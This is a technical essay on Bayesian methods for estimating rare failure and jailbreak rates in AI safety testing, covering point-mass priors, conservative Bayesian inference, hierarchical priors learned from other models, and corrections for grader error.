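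New attacks can change a model's jailbreak rate even if the model stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability relative to an operational profile, the distribution of tasks that users send, and separate it from security, which has to assume an adversary. The profile may be fairly stable for refusal rates on ordinary harmful requests, but it isn't for jailbreak rates, because attackers drop the methods that fail and copy the ones that work. Last year's 5,000 attack attempts therefore may not represent future attacks.

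When a test reveals a failure, a developer can fix it, discard the old results and start a new test. According to Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Their example uses a uniform prior and requires a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will be free of failures. That takes 4,602 demands if none fail, or 9,229 in total if one does. A developer who patches each successful jailbreak and restarts the count faces the lower requirement each time.

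An evaluator who half-trusts an old record can write the doubt into the prior. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure that the developer's record carries over, and otherwise falls back on a uniform prior. Three failures in 100 tests have a probability of about 0.023% under the old record and 1/101, or 0.99%, under the uniform prior. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the record carries over drops to

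0.9 × 0.023% / (0.9 × 0.023% + 0.1 × 0.99%) = 17%

The estimated failure rate is then 3.3%. It would be 0.16% with no doubt about the record, so a 10% doubt is enough for three failures to outweigh 5,000 old tests.

After a clean run, the same prior gives an estimate of 0.10%, and the auditor's trust in the old record rises from 90% to 99.9%. That increase is too large, and it happens because the uniform alternative makes many failures likely. If the alternative is Beta(1, 99), the clean run raises the auditor's trust only to 94%.

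### The belief that the rate is exactly zero

A developer might go further and say that the model never gives this kind of answer. No Beta prior can express that, because a Beta distribution assigns zero probability to any single rate, including zero. As noted above, the uniform prior gives only even odds that a clean run will continue for as long again, and the chance falls towards zero as the further run gets longer.

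*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes Harold Jeffreys's objection that a uniform prior "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". If every apple tree anyone has examined bears apples, people come to believe that all apple trees do, but under a uniform prior no number of such observations would justify that belief.

The solution is a point mass, a lump of prior probability on one exact value. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the general idea to Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys, and the first worked version to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane in 1932. Haldane put a probability k on a rate of exactly zero and spread the rest over positive rates. Let C be the chance of a clean run if the rate isn't zero. After the run, the probability that the rate is exactly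 zero is

k/(k + (1 − k) · C)

With a uniform spread, C is 1/(n + 1), and the formula becomes (n + 1)k/(nk + 1). For k = 1/2 and 100 clean tests, this gives 50.5/51, or 99.0%. With a Jeffreys spread and the same k and n, C is 5.63%, and the result is 1/1.0563, or 94.7%.

| Rest of the prior | Chance of 100 clean tests if the rate isn't zero | Probability of exactly zero after 100 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
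|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.99% | 99.0% | 18 |
| Jeffreys | 5.6% | 94.7% | 115 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 49.7% | 66.8% | 1,782 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 78.3% | 56.1% | over 50 trillion |

All four rows start with even odds on a perfect model. As with the Bayes factors above, clean tests count for much less when the alternative puts most of its probability on low failure rates. The last column also has an awkward consequence, because the upper 95% credible bound is exactly 0% once a failure rate of zero has 95% probability. With a uniform spread, an evaluator could report that bound after 18 clean tests.

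Haldane's prior also lowers the predicted chance that the next test fails. With k = 1/2 and a uniform spread, that chance is 1/(n + 2)² after n clean tests, or about 1 in 10,400 after 100, compared with 1 in 102 under the uniform prior alone. Jeffreys proposed a similar prior in 1933, with a third of the probability at zero, a third at one and a third in between. The first clean test rules out a failure rate of one, and after that the probability that the rate is exactly zero is the same as under Haldane's prior.

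In one of Haldane's examples, k came from biology. He wanted to know whether two genes of a primrose lay on different chromosomes, in which case offspring would show new combinations of the traits exactly half the time. The plant has 12 pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two random genes have an 11/12 probability of lying on different ones. In a family of 400 seedlings, 160 had new combinations, which lowered the probability that the genes were on different chromosomes from 92% to 2.8%. Nobody has a comparable count for the share of language models that never fail.

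For a language model that chooses its words at random, exact zero is usually false. At each step the model gives every word in its vocabulary some probability, however small, so every harmful answer has a positive probability too. There are exceptions:

- The developer can use a decoding rule that discards improbable words, which may remove every path to a harmful answer.
- A filter outside the model can block a fixed pattern, such as a particular string of text, every time.
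- Under greedy decoding, a model that refuses a given prompt once will always refuse it. This doesn't carry over to random sampling.

Otherwise, a point mass at zero can only stand for rates too small to matter. An evaluator who means that should name the threshold, for example one in a billion, because readers who see "we are 99% sure that the rate is below one in a billion" will ask how 100 tests could show it. The tests can't show it, because the prior put half its probability below that threshold and the tests only eliminated some of the alternatives.

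### What engineers of safety-critical software do

*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives software engineers formulas that combine random tests, prior assumptions about the failure probability and information about which inputs the software will receive. An engineer can adjust the estimate when the expected inputs change. This adjustment would be useful for a language model that moves from one mix of ordinary users to another, but it doesn't help with attacks that nobody has invented yet.

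Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, ask when a long run of successes is enough to certify a product, prompted by reports that software caused the two Boeing 737 Max crashes. They conclude that it depends on the prior, and they favour priors with point masses. One of these, which Singpurwalla and Wilson proposed in 2004 for software that its makers have already vetted and debugged, puts masses at zero and one with little probability in between. It gives a high probability of no future failures after only a few clean tests, but relying on that result requires the earlier vetting to have been done well.

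Singpurwalla and Lai also say, mistakenly, that some Beta priors have a point mass at one end. A prior such as Beta(0.1, 1) can act much like one over a limited number of future tests. After 100 clean tests, it gives a 63% chance that the next 10,000 will be clean, compared with 1% under the uniform prior, but that chance still falls to zero as the number of future tests grows.

A group centred on City University in London took a different approach, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, so the method finds the one least favourable to the claim under assessment and reports the result under that prior.

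Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea with a bound that needs no test data. Let d be the assessor's doubt that the rate is at most y. The worst prior puts the confident part, 1 − d, at y and the doubtful part at a rate of one, so the probability that the next demand fails is at most

(1 − d) · y + d = d + y − dy

They had heard engineers argue that being 99% sure of a rate below 0.001% was as good as being certain of a rate below 0.1%. Here the doubt d is 0.01 and the claimed rate y is 0.00001, so the bound is 1.001%, about ten times the engineers' 0.1%. To support 0.1%, the doubt would have to be below 0.099%. Claiming a lower y would barely reduce the bound, because almost all of it comes from the doubt.

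Clean tests help by making high rates implausible. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) look for the smallest posterior confidence that a partial belief allows. For one stated belief and n independent clean tests, finding this minimum takes four steps. Let L be the limit the rate must stay below, with L greater than y.

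1. The confident part of the prior, 1 − d, has to lie somewhere between 0 and y. A clean run is least likely at y, so the worst prior puts all of it there. Its contribution is (1 − d)(1 − y)ⁿ.
2. The doubtful part, d, can lie anywhere above y. Between y and L it would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it above L.
3. Above L, a clean run is most likely just past the limit. The contribution of the doubtful part is therefore d(1 − L)ⁿ.
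4. The smallest posterior probability of a rate within the limit is the first contribution divided by the sum of both.

An assessor who is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and who then sees 100 clean tests, can be at least 95.7% confident that the rate is at most 1%. The minimum comes from a prior that puts 90% of its probability at 0.1% and 10% just above 1%. The two parts contribute 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.814 and 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.037, and the confidence is 0.814/0.851. For an assessor who starts only 50% sure, the minimum is 71%, and reaching 95% would take 326 clean tests.

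How much clean tests can raise confidence depends on the gap between y and L. If the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is below a limit of 1% and has no view about lower rates, the worst prior puts 90% of its probability just below the limit and 10% just above it. A clean run is equally likely in either case, so confidence stays at 90% after any number of clean tests.

A single failure has an even stronger effect, reducing the confidence to zero. The worst prior then puts the confident part at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. Salako and Muhammad make the same point about predictions of future demands and conclude that the assessor also needs to believe that the software is very good but not perfect. They also stress that the worst prior isn't anyone's opinion. The assessor has to defend only the stated beliefs, which answers part of Kadane's complaint about curves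 chosen for convenience.

Assuming the worst prior consistent with a partial specification can greatly increase the testing needed. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000. For the claim about the next 46 demands, the worst prior with those probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands, compared with 4,602 for the uniform prior. The worst prior also changes with the claim, so an assessor can't use one "cautious" prior for everything. A prior that is conservative for the next 46 demands may not be conservative for the next 1,000.

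Salako and Zhao use the method to examine the assumption that tests are independent. In their model, a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. Suppose the failure rate is 1%. If tests are independent, there is a 37% chance that 100 tests in a row produce no failures. If λ is 50%, failures cluster and that chance rises to 60%. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. A red team that sends many variations of one attack in a row should expect such clusters.

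### Reporting a range of priors

HIP-LLM, a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, applies related ideas to language models. The user gives ranges for the numbers that define the prior, and the software reports an envelope, the lowest and highest posterior curves that those ranges allow. It does this for single task types, for groups of task types that share a prior, and for the whole model, weighted by how people use it. Conservative Bayesian inference reports only the pessimistic end of the range. HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a fresh chat, so it doesn't cover agents whose tasks depend on one another.

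Anyone who computes such a range by hand has to check every combination of the extremes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use an introductory example with three heads in ten coin tosses, where both parameters of the Beta prior vary from 1 to 3. They print a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for the posterior mean, but the correct range is 0.29 to 0.43. The lowest value, 4/14, comes from Beta(1, 3), and the highest, 6/14, comes from Beta(3, 1).

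Suppose reasonable people expect failure rates between 0.1% and 5% on a safety test and give their expectations the weight of 10 to 100 tests. After three failures in 100 tests, their estimates range from 1.6% to 4.0%. After no failures in 100, they range from 0.009% to 2.5%, a factor of 275. An evaluator who published only a single estimate from the second range would mostly be reporting their own prior.

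A decision-maker can't tell what to do from a wide range alone, so it helps to report the point where the decision changes. For example, the rule requiring a 95% probability of a failure rate below 2% is met by 100 clean tests under the Jeffreys prior but not under the uniform prior. Among priors that add equal numbers of imagined failures and non-failures, the model passes with up to 0.54 of each, so it passes only narrowly under the Jeffreys prior, which adds 0.5. With 148 clean tests, it would also pass under the uniform prior, and with about 235 it would pass with two imagined failures.

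The conservative bound doesn't require a Beta curve. The next table uses the 1% limit. It shows how sure someone must have been before the tests that the failure rate was at most 0.1% in order to reach 95% worst-case confidence.

| Clean tests | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 300 | 56% |
| 500 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

A board member who distrusts the developer's prior doesn't have to write another one, only to ask whether, before the 300 clean tests, they would have given at least a 56% chance that the model fails at most once in 1,000 requests. That 0.1% threshold is a choice, so an evaluator should publish the table for more than one value. With a threshold of 0.5%, the prior confidence needed after 300 clean tests rises to 81%.

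## Can the prior be learned from other models and prompts?

An evaluator can use the spread of failure rates among similar models as the prior for a new model, instead of asking someone how safe it is likely to be. A hierarchical model does this for a whole group of models or benchmark of prompts at once. It works well when the group has produced some failures, but when nearly every failure count is zero, the result depends mostly on what the evaluator assumed about the group.

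### How a group of models shares a prior

The calculation has five steps:

1. Each model has its own failure rate, and its number of failures follows the binomial formula.
2. The rates of all the models come from one shared Beta(a, b) distribution, whose a and b are unknown.
3. For any choice of a and b, the evaluator calculates the probability of each model's result, averaged over the rates that the model might have. For x failures in n tests, this is C(n, x) · B(x + a, n − x + b)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function.
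4. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities together and finds the a and b that make the product largest.
5. The fitted Beta(a, b) then serves as the prior for each model, so the estimate for a model is (x + a)/(n + a + b).

The ranking example had two models, one with no failures in 50 tests and the other with one failure in 400. If we add three more models, the best-fitting shared distribution is about Beta(1.08, 53.1), which has a mean of 2.0% and the same weight as about 54 imagined tests.

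| Model | Failures | Observed rate | Uniform prior | Learned prior | Learned prior's share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 50 | 0% | 1.92% | 1.04% | 52% |
| B | 1 in 400 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.46% | 12% |
| C | 3 in 100 | 3.00% | 3.92% | 2.65% | 35% |
| D | 2 in 200 | 1.00% | 1.49% | 1.21% | 21% |
| E | 20 in 400 | 5.00% | 5.22% | 4.64% | 12% |

The uniform prior raises all five estimates because it pulls them towards 50%. The learned prior pulls them towards 2%, so A, B and D go up while C and E go down. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage. Model A's estimate moves furthest relative to its data because A has the fewest tests.

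Five models are too few to estimate a and b precisely, but step 4 treats the fitted values as exact. Their standard errors are about 0.9 and 50, nearly as large as the estimates. The five results are 61% as probable under Beta(0.5, 20) as under the best fit, and 75% as probable under Beta(2, 100). Model A's estimated failure rate would be 0.71% under the first and 1.32% under the second. A fully Bayesian analysis accounts for this uncertainty by giving a and b their own prior, called a hyperprior, and averaging over the values that are plausible given the data.

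A simpler method learns the prior's mean from other evaluations and fixes its weight in advance. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses this method for a competition in which programs predict an AI system's results from a few revealed answers. It takes the mean, m, from public results and gives it the weight of two imagined tests, so after s successes in n revealed answers the prediction is (2m + s)/(2 + n).

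For rare failures, a weight of two produces a prior close to Haldane's. If public results suggest a failure rate of 0.5%, the prior is Beta(0.01, 1.99). Ten clean tests lower the estimate to 0.08%, while one failure in ten raises it to 8.4%. With a method tuned on ordinary benchmarks, a short safety test would therefore change the estimate far too much.

### Tasks that always or never succeed

The same calculation works for prompts. Its best-known use in AI evaluation is in HiBayES, a software package from UK AISI. The paper *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) applies the calculation to the GAIA tasks mentioned earlier, which models tend to solve either always or never. The data were 11,650 results from four models on 165 tasks, with about ten attempts per task at each setting.

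Their model predicts an average success rate, p, from the AI model, the task, its difficulty and the amount of reasoning allowed. A plain binomial version uses p directly. The beta-binomial version draws the actual success rate from a Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ) distribution, where φ is the weight. A small φ spreads the rates towards zero and one, while a large φ keeps them close to p. The UK AI Security Institute reported a better fit for the beta-binomial version on WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports a similar improvement on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a test of AI agents.

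A learned prior can fix the problem that arises when every prompt gets its own default prior. Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts ten times, fails every time on two of them and never fails on the other 98. Separate Jeffreys priors give an average failure rate of

(98 × 0.5 + 2 × 10.5)/(100 × 11) = 6.4%

If the evaluator fits the shared distribution instead, a and b both shrink towards zero while their ratio approaches 2 to 98. In the limit, 2% of prompts always fail and the rest never fail, so the estimated average failure rate equals the observed 2%.

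However, this fit also makes the evaluator certain that the 98 other prompts never fail, which ten samples of each can't show. A hyperprior prevents this certainty. Luettgau and colleagues gave φ an exponential prior with a mean of 10. When p is 50%, the Beta curve is U-shaped only if φ is below 2, which has a probability of 18% under their prior. Their prior therefore made the U shape in the GAIA data unlikely in advance. Thousands of results can outweigh such a prior, but a handful of failures in a safety test might not.

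### Comparison with simple averages

The GAIA analysis supports HiBayES better than the comparison with simple averages does. In that comparison, Luettgau and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). They warn that the ordinary standard errors are much narrower than these intervals and could make readers overconfident.

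But an interval of one standard error on each side of an estimate contains the true value in only about 68% of repeated samples. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives ordinary 95% intervals of 44.2% to 49.8% and 83.1% to 84.9%, almost the same as the hierarchical ones. With thousands of questions in each group, sharing information between the groups changes very little.

The two methods do give different estimates of overall performance. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate lies midway between the success rates for coding and reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues call the higher figure an overestimate, but it applies to a user whose requests have the same mix as the data. The hierarchical estimate applies to a user who asks for coding and reasoning equally often.

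The failure rate on a safety suite also depends on how its prompts are weighted. If a model fails on none of 9,000 plain harmful requests and on 50 of 1,000 jailbreaks, its failure rate is 0.5% over all prompts and 2.5% if both groups count equally. An evaluator has to choose between these weightings before choosing a prior.

In the HiBayES paper, Luettgau and colleagues say that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies completely inside the other's. This rule is dangerous for small tests. With a uniform prior, the shortest 95% interval for model A in the table runs from 0% to 5.7%, and model B's runs from about 0.01% to 1.2%. Under the rule, the models would count as equivalent, although A's failure rate could be ten times B's. A's interval contains B's only because A had so few tests.

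Other studies support hierarchical models more directly. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) found that analysing several data sets jointly gave smaller estimation errors than averaging the results on each one. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models from the HiBayES package with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related results. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. Neither result is specific to failure rates near zero.

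### What shape do real failure rates have?

The most useful evidence on safety tests comes from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the share of harmful prompts that would get at least one unsafe answer in 1,000 attempts. To check the predictions, they sampled each of 159 prompts 10,000 times in each of 12 set-ups, which combined an attack method, a target model and a grader.

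Their baseline uses each prompt's observed failure rate, so it predicts that a prompt with no failures in 100 attempts will never fail.

Feng and colleagues instead fit a shared Beta(a, b) distribution to all the prompts. Under that distribution, the share of prompts still without a failure after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵃ. If S is the share of prompts that failed at least once in the first 100 attempts, the predicted share after 1,000 is

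1 − (1 − S) · (100/1,000)ᵃ

The prediction missed the true share by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results table average 1.66.) The formula doesn't contain b, so the improvement comes from S and from learning a, the number of imagined failures.

The fitted values of *a* run from 0.15 to 1.44, with a median of about 0.6, so the Jeffreys prior's value of 1/2 is well within the range. For a prompt with no failures in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one in the next 900 is about 68% under the Jeffreys prior, 90% under the uniform prior, and only 29% in the set-up where *a* is 0.15.

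The Jeffreys prior does much worse near a failure rate of one. The fitted values of b range from 0.44 to 16.16. In eight of the 12 set-ups, b is above 1 and a is below 1, so the curve is high near zero and does not rise near one. Only two set-ups have the U shape of the Jeffreys prior, and both put more weight near zero than near one. In the remaining two, the target model failed more often than not.

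The prior's shape near zero can matter more than its average. In one set-up, with a = 0.54 and b = 16.16, a single attempt succeeds 3.2% of the time on average, and 88% of prompts succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. In another, with a = 0.15 and b = 0.50, a single attempt succeeds 23% of the time on average, but only 72% of prompts succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Most of the successes in the second set-up come from prompts that succeed nearly every time, while a large share of the other prompts hardly ever succeed.

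This gives some support to Jeffreys's a = 1/2 when a prompt faces repeated attacks, but the evidence is limited. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, whose average failure rates per attempt ranged from 3% to 68%, but not the most expensive frontier models. They say the fitted values are specific to one set of prompts and one set-up.

The Beta curve passed their statistical checks in nine of the 12 set-ups, was marginal in one and failed in two. They suggest that the poor fits had too many prompts with failure rates close to zero or one. A Beta distribution also implies that every prompt will eventually fail, so they describe an extension in which some share of prompts never does. Even in the set-ups where the curve failed the checks, the predictions were close to the measured results.

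With a fixed number of attempts, an evaluator who wants to learn a prior this way should usually test more prompts rather than sample each one more times. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, a = 0.4 and b = 4, Feng and colleagues got their most precise estimate of a with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts.

### Priors on the log-odds scale

HiBayES and many similar tools put a normal prior on the logit, or log-odds, of the average rate θ, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), instead of a Beta prior on θ itself. A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, a rate of 1% has a logit of −4.6, and each further tenfold reduction lowers the logit by about 2.3. The logit has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easy to add the effects of a model, a task and a prompt.

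The standard deviation of a normal prior with mean 0 strongly affects how much probability it puts on extreme rates, even if the prior looks vague on the log-odds scale. Rates of 1% and 99% have log-odds of −4.6 and 4.6. With a standard deviation of 1.5, they are 4.6/1.5 = 3.1 standard deviations from the centre, so only 0.2% of the prior lies outside that range. With a standard deviation of 10, they are 0.46 standard deviations from the centre, and 65% of the prior lies outside the range. The table shows how these priors affect the conclusions from a test with no failures.

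| Prior | Prior probability outside 1% to 99% | Mean after 0 in 100 | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal logit, standard deviation 1 | 0.0004% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Normal logit, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2.0% | 0.98% | 2.9% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 12.8% | 0.50% | 1.9% |
| Normal logit, standard deviation 10 | 65% | 0.11% | 0.6% |

The two default Beta priors fall between the normal priors in width. On the logit scale, the uniform prior has a standard deviation of 1.8 and the Jeffreys prior has one of π, or about 3.1. An analyst who chooses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 to limit the prior's influence ends up near Haldane's prior, which is flat in the log-odds, and reports a bound about a fifth of the one from the uniform prior.

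Luettgau and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for the overall average in their examples and called such priors mildly informative. That prior puts 95% of its probability between 12% and 88%, which is reasonable for coding and reasoning questions. For a harmful-request test, it would be a strong and mistaken assumption, because a failure rate of 0.5% is more than five standard deviations from the centre. After 100 tests with no failures, this prior gives an estimated failure rate of 3.4%, about seven times the Jeffreys estimate.

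The prior on the spread between groups can be just as strong. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between the two groups a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which puts about 95% probability on values below 0.2. The groups' success rates of 47% and 84% are about 1.8 apart in logits, but there were thousands of questions, enough to outweigh the prior. In a safety suite, failure rates of 0.1% on plain requests and 5% on jailbreaks would be about four logits apart. With few tests, the same prior would pull the two estimates together, making plain requests look riskier and jailbreaks look safer than they are.

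Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks and doubt that a uniform prior on performance is usually reasonable. An evaluator who copies their code should run these checks and choose new numbers for the prior when rates are near zero.

The report AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also discusses this family of models. It compares plain averages with generalised linear mixed models, which typically assume that question difficulties follow a normal distribution on a scale such as the logit, and estimate its spread from the data. It reports advantages for the mixed models when they are "well specified". This condition is hard to check in a safety test, because a handful of failures can't show whether the prompts' failure rates follow a normal curve on that scale.

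### A penalty can be a prior

Some analysts use a prior without calling it one when they regularise a model, which means penalising extreme parameter values during fitting. A penalty on the square of a parameter has the same effect on the best estimate as a normal prior centred on zero.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind in a widely quoted measure of AI capability. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve that shows how each AI model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure maximised ten times the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the results) minus β², where β is the steepness of the curve. Dividing by ten gives

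log-likelihood − β²/10

The logarithm of a normal density with mean 0 and variance σ² is −β²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The penalty is therefore equivalent to a normal prior on the steepness, centered on zero, with a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2. A steepness of zero would mean that success is unrelated to task length, which nobody believes. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

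A later test in METR's note is better evidence for learned priors. It pulled each model's steepness towards the average of all the models instead of towards zero. Predictions for tasks left out of the fit kept improving as the pull got stronger, and the best version gave every model the same steepness. The data on any one model were too noisy to justify a separate value.

The same note shows how sensitive a fitted curve can be to rare failures when success is nearly certain. METR's curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but AI models do occasionally fail them. When Claude Opus 4.6's results were changed so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The estimate fell because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on easy tasks. One alternative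 caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, which is also an assumption about failure rates near zero.

### When nearly every count is zero

Suppose an evaluator wants to learn a shared prior from five models that each pass all 100 tests. The prior has a mean, m, and a weight, w. A high weight means that the models have similar failure rates, and a low weight means that most are very safe and a few are not.

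The best fit here has m at zero, which makes five clean runs certain for any weight w. Step 4 therefore returns a failure rate of exactly zero for every model and can't determine w.

Giving m a uniform prior solves only part of the problem. For small m, the probability that one model passes n tests is about

exp(−m · w · [1/w + 1/(w + 1) + … + 1/(w + n − 1)])

With one model, n independent tests of m would give about exp(−m · n). The model's n tests therefore provide as much information about the group's mean as a number of independent tests equal to w times the sum in brackets. For n = 100 and w = 1, this number is about 5 per model, or 26 for all five models. As w increases, it approaches 100 per model, or 500 in total.

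| Assumed weight, w | Tests' worth of information about the mean | Estimate for a sixth, untested model | Estimate for each tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 3.8% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 122 | 0.81% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 348 | 0.29% | 0.14% |
| All rates equal | 500 | 0.20% | 0.20% |

The estimate for an untested model varies by a factor of 19 across the rows, and no failure has occurred that could help choose between them. Assuming that the models differ widely lowers the estimate for the models that passed but raises it for an untested model, so no single value of w is cautious for both.

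A full hierarchical analysis would give w a hyperprior and average over the rows. The hyperprior would then determine how much each row counts, so the result would still depend on a choice of prior, even though averaging looks more objective than picking a row. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point about sparse capability data, saying that with one data point per task, such a model would give results that are "very prior-driven".

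A few failures help a lot in learning the prior, especially if they are spread unevenly across models. In the example of models A to E, one model failed once in 400 tests and another failed 20 times in 400, which is strong evidence that their failure rates differ. An evaluator who has seen no failures could include older models that did fail, but must then argue that the older models resemble the new ones.

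### Who belongs in the group?

Shrinkage assumes that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect one member of the group to be safer than another. If that is wrong, the failures of unsafe models can raise the estimated failure rate of a safe one. Suppose model A has a filter that blocks almost every harmful answer and the other four models do not. Model A's estimate of 1.04% then comes entirely from models without the filter.

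The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a sixth model fails two of its first ten tests. With the prior learned from models A to E, its estimated failure rate is

(2 + 1.08)/(10 + 54.2) = 4.8%

although the observed rate is 20%. Under the learned prior, two or more failures in ten had a probability of only 2.5%, so the evaluator should suspect that this model doesn't belong with the others. If the model had passed all ten tests by luck, there would have been no such warning, and its estimate would have been 1.7%.

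An evaluator can add known differences to the statistical model, as HiBayES does with task difficulty and reasoning effort. Models with an external filter could have a different average from models without one, and the two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested would also need different averages. But each extra average needs its own data, and five models don't provide enough to estimate many.

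The choice of group also gives a developer some control over the result. A company could learn the prior from its own safest earlier versions, while a critic could learn it from every model on the market, and both would say that their prior came from data. The evaluator should therefore choose the group before testing and publish each member's counts, so that readers can drop a model and refit the prior.

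## What if the grader errs more often than the model fails?

The calculations so far treat the grader's labels as correct. But few evaluators have a person check every response. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found human annotation in only 13. Most of the papers used classifiers or other language models as graders, and some searched for refusal phrases. All of these methods make mistakes, and when a model hardly ever fails, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the model's failures.

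Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 tests, and its grader flags 90% of failures but also 1% of harmless responses. Let d be the detection rate, the share of failures that the grader flags, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of non-failures that it flags. The expected share of flagged responses is

p = θ · d + (1 − θ) · f = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.09%

The observed failure rate is about eleven times the true one, and about 92% of the flags (0.999/1.089) are false alarms. A model that never failed would still have an observed failure rate of 1%.

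*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same formula to adjust a target. With this grader, the evaluator has to show that the flagged share is below 1.089% to show that the true rate is below 0.1%. Even if f is known exactly, a model that never fails needs about 37,000 tests to have an even chance of passing at 95% confidence. With a perfect grader, it would always pass after 2,995 tests.

### The standard correction

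Solving the formula for θ gives

θ = (p − f)/(d − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. In the example, the correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

Correcting for grader error can produce a negative rate when applied to real counts. In 1,000 tests, the grader flags about 11 responses on average. If it flags only five, the corrected rate is (0.005 − 0.01)/0.89, or −0.56%. Any count below ten gives a negative result, which happens about 35% of the time. Evaluators usually replace a negative rate with zero, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) describes. A model can therefore get a perfect score because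 its grader raised fewer false alarms than expected.

The evaluator also has to estimate f and d from responses that people have labelled. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the grader's error rates from three labels for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used more labels, found three false alarms in 94 cases, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed share was below 3.2%. With a grader like that, a safety evaluator couldn't distinguish a failure rate of 1% from zero.

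When failures are rare, an error in f usually distorts the estimated failure rate more than an error in d. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, f is 1% and d is 90%, an evaluator who believes that f is 0.5% would estimate a failure rate of 0.66%. One who believes that d is 60% would estimate 0.15%.

### Priors on the grader's errors

A Bayesian analysis gives θ, d and f each a prior and estimates all three together from the flags on the test and the grader's results on labelled failures and non-failures. Because the priors allow only rates between 0 and 1, the estimate of θ can't be negative.

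Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, applied this method to an antibody survey in California. Of 3,330 people, 50 (1.5%) tested positive. The survey's researchers adjusted for demographics and reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected. But the test had given two false positives in 401 checks on known negatives, and had detected 103 of 122 known positives. With uniform priors on the infection rate, specificity and sensitivity, Gelman and Carpenter got a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8% for the infection rate, so false positives could have accounted for every positive result.

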